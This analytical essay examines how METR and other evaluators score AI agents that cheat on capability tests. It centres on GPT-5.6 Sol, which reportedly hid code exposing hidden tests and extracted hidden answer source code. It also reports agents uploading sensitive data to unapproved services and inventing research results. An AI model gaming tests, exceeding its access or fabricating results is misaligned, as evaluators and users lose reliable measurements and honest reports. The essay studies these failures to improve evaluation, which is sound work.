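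The models METR currently tests are close to this position. Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours.

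METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few tasks can substantially change a strong model's result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Almost all of the difference came from five research tasks in RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. METR considers Opus 4.6's high scores on them legitimate, but marking those runs as cheating would have changed the headline figure by hours.

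When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. So marking a strong model's shortcuts on short tasks as failures could raise its time horizon, even though an evaluator would expect it to fall.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then several human reviewers check them and settle the scores. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reports that a monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs and that people confirmed 14 of them as reward hacks. Counting those 14 as failures reduced METR's estimate for the model from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Automatically failing every flagged run would also have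 penalised the model for the 13 that reviewers cleared.

The gap was wider for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its results in April 2026. gentic.news reports a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. It is a weak source, since it relays the numbers from an unnamed observer and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate by itself. If the numbers are right, the scoring rule also affects how GPT-5.4 compares with Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of about 12 hours. A fair comparison under the success rule would also require rescoring Opus 4.6 with any cheating of its own counted as success.

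In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol hid code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
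|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest estimate is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the set. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale on which someone weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

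The confidence intervals don't cover uncertainty about which scoring rule is right. They allow for a different draw of tasks and runs, but each is calculated as if its own scoring rule were correct, which is why the interval for the first estimate excludes both of the others. The choice of rule also matters far more than the statistical choices METR examined in March. Reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, whereas the scoring rule changes Sol's by a factor of more than 20. That factor was about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2.3 for GPT-5.4. More frequent cheating probably explains part of the growth, but stronger models also pass more of the long tasks, so the same number of disputed runs would have a larger effect on them.

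METR explains that discarding Sol's cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. This is why the interval is so wide, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. For example, if the invented agent had taken the shortcut in every 16-hour run, only the one-hour tasks would remain. A pass rate of 90% on those fits a horizon of 3 hours if *β* is 2, 9 hours if *β* is 1, and 81 hours if *β* is 0.5, and there would be no way to tell from the remaining data which is right.

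Since then, METR has been cautious about publishing figures for the strongest models. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with an estimate of 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That was still the latest entry in early September, and METR had not added Sol. METR says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and it has one "that we can stand behind". It had not published estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 either, but it has limited capacity and skips some models, so their absence isn't evidence that they cheated.

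### Should an unintended success count?

Counting cheating as failure keeps the score tied to the skill the test was built to measure. It also prevents developers from raising a model's score by training it, deliberately or not, to find holes in tests. An agent that copies the expected answer hasn't done the job for a customer who wants working software, so failure seems the right result.

The case for using this rule to compare models is good but incomplete. Kwa and colleagues point out that much of the uncertainty in time horizons comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way. Someone who appears to work at METR makes the same argument in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post that criticises the wide intervals and the shortage of long tasks. The commenter agrees that there are too few long tasks, but says that differences between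 models are generally significant anyway. Cheating weakens this defence because some models cheat more than others. A model that often cheats has fewer runs in which to show what it can do honestly, so the failure rule lowers its score more. Sol's 11.3 hours therefore reflects both its ability and its willingness to follow the rules.

A test of dangerous capability is meant to avoid underestimating what the system could do. An attacker doesn't have to follow the intended route, so in ExploitGym the number of correct flags is a better guide to the danger than the smaller number of successes. If such a test counts leaving the intended route as failure, it can make a model look safe even though the model broke in another way.

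But the larger number is a better estimate only if the unintended route would also exist outside the test. Attackers could find a second vulnerability in a real program, but the hidden source code that Sol extracted was there because the evaluator needed something to check answers against. METR uses the time horizon partly to judge whether a model could automate AI research, and research problems don't usually come with an answer hidden nearby. Counting Sol's cheating as success would exaggerate its ability to do research, though the same runs are evidence that it can find weaknesses in a computer system. That ability is dangerous too, and should be measured separately as hacking skill.

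An evaluator deciding whether a model is too dangerous can calculate the score under both rules and see whether the decision changes. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When it counted the reward hacks as successes and removed seven tasks that the model seemed to have failed for unfair reasons, the time horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so its conclusion was the same under either rule.

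This approach failed for Sol because the success rule gave a figure far too high to be reassuring. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but the trend is weak support for it. A capability test is supposed to reveal when a model departs from the trend, and an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret a failed test can't detect such a departure.

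The case for discarding runs is weaker. Discarding suits a fault that affects runs at random, such as a network failure, but agents don't take shortcuts at random. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. A time horizon depends most on these long tasks, and METR has fewer of them than of shorter ones. Discarding makes sense mainly when the evaluator plans to repair the task and replace the missing runs.

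### Grading the action itself

None of these scoring rules reflects how serious the agent's action was. An agent that looks up a puzzle's solution and one that attacks the evaluator's computers would both get zero under the failure rule. An agent that attacks the computers and then solves the task properly might get full marks.

OpenAI grades actions by how a user would react. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took real coding tasks from its own employees and measured how often the model did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Transformer reports a rate of about 0.25% of tasks, well above GPT-5.5's. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. This standard doesn't depend on an intended route, so it also covers harm done on the way to a correct answer. But it has only one threshold, so a leak of confidential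 data counts the same as an invented result, even though the leak may be impossible to undo and the invented result may be easy to correct.

A severity scale, like the 1-to-8 scale in the study of overeager coding agents, can separate trivial oversteps from critical acts. Adding up the points loses much of that benefit, because eight trivial oversteps then score the same as one critical act. The number of actions at each level is more informative than the total.

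Evaluators also have to choose between rating what an action did and rating what it could have done. Every unsanctioned action in AISI's July test would score zero for actual harm, which would poorly describe an agent whose attack failed because a maintainer was careful. Potential harm is a better basis for judging the agent, but someone has to estimate what would have happened if the people it dealt with had been less alert. Reviewers may reasonably disagree about that estimate, so each rating needs a written reason.

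A single persistent agent can account for most of the actions, as one did in July, so a report should count both runs and actions. AISI's monitor does this for its hacking tests.

### What a separate report has to contain

Reporting cheating separately means readers don't have to rely on one number to answer several questions, but they can't answer any of them if the report says only that a model "sometimes cheated". They need four counts for each task: clean passes, passes with a violation, clean failures and failures with a violation. With these, they can calculate the score under each scoring rule and see whether violations are concentrated in the hardest tasks. To calculate a time horizon, they also need each task's length.

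The rates that The Decoder lists from AISI's study of five models cover all attempts to cheat, without separating successful attempts from failed ones. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge none includes a successful cheat. This review protects the capability scores from the cheating AISI can find, but it takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could make such checks difficult. AISI cites METR's test of Sol as a case where cheating seriously affected an evaluation.

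Violation counts are hard to interpret without the rules the evaluator applied. The wording of an agent's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so a report should include those instructions. It should also explain how the evaluator found the violations, how many flagged runs people confirmed, and how many known cases the monitor missed. For each kind of violation, readers need to know what the agent did, how serious it was, and whether the same route would be open outside the test. Evaluators can describe the route in general terms if the details would help someone exploit it.

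METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives most of the information readers need to interpret the score, including the number of runs, the number flagged and confirmed, the monitor's success rate on known cases, and the estimate under both rules. METR's summary of the Sol results gives three estimates and two examples of cheating, but not the number of runs it reclassified, so readers can't tell whether the difference between 11.3 hours and 270 hours comes from hundreds of runs or from a handful on the longest tasks.
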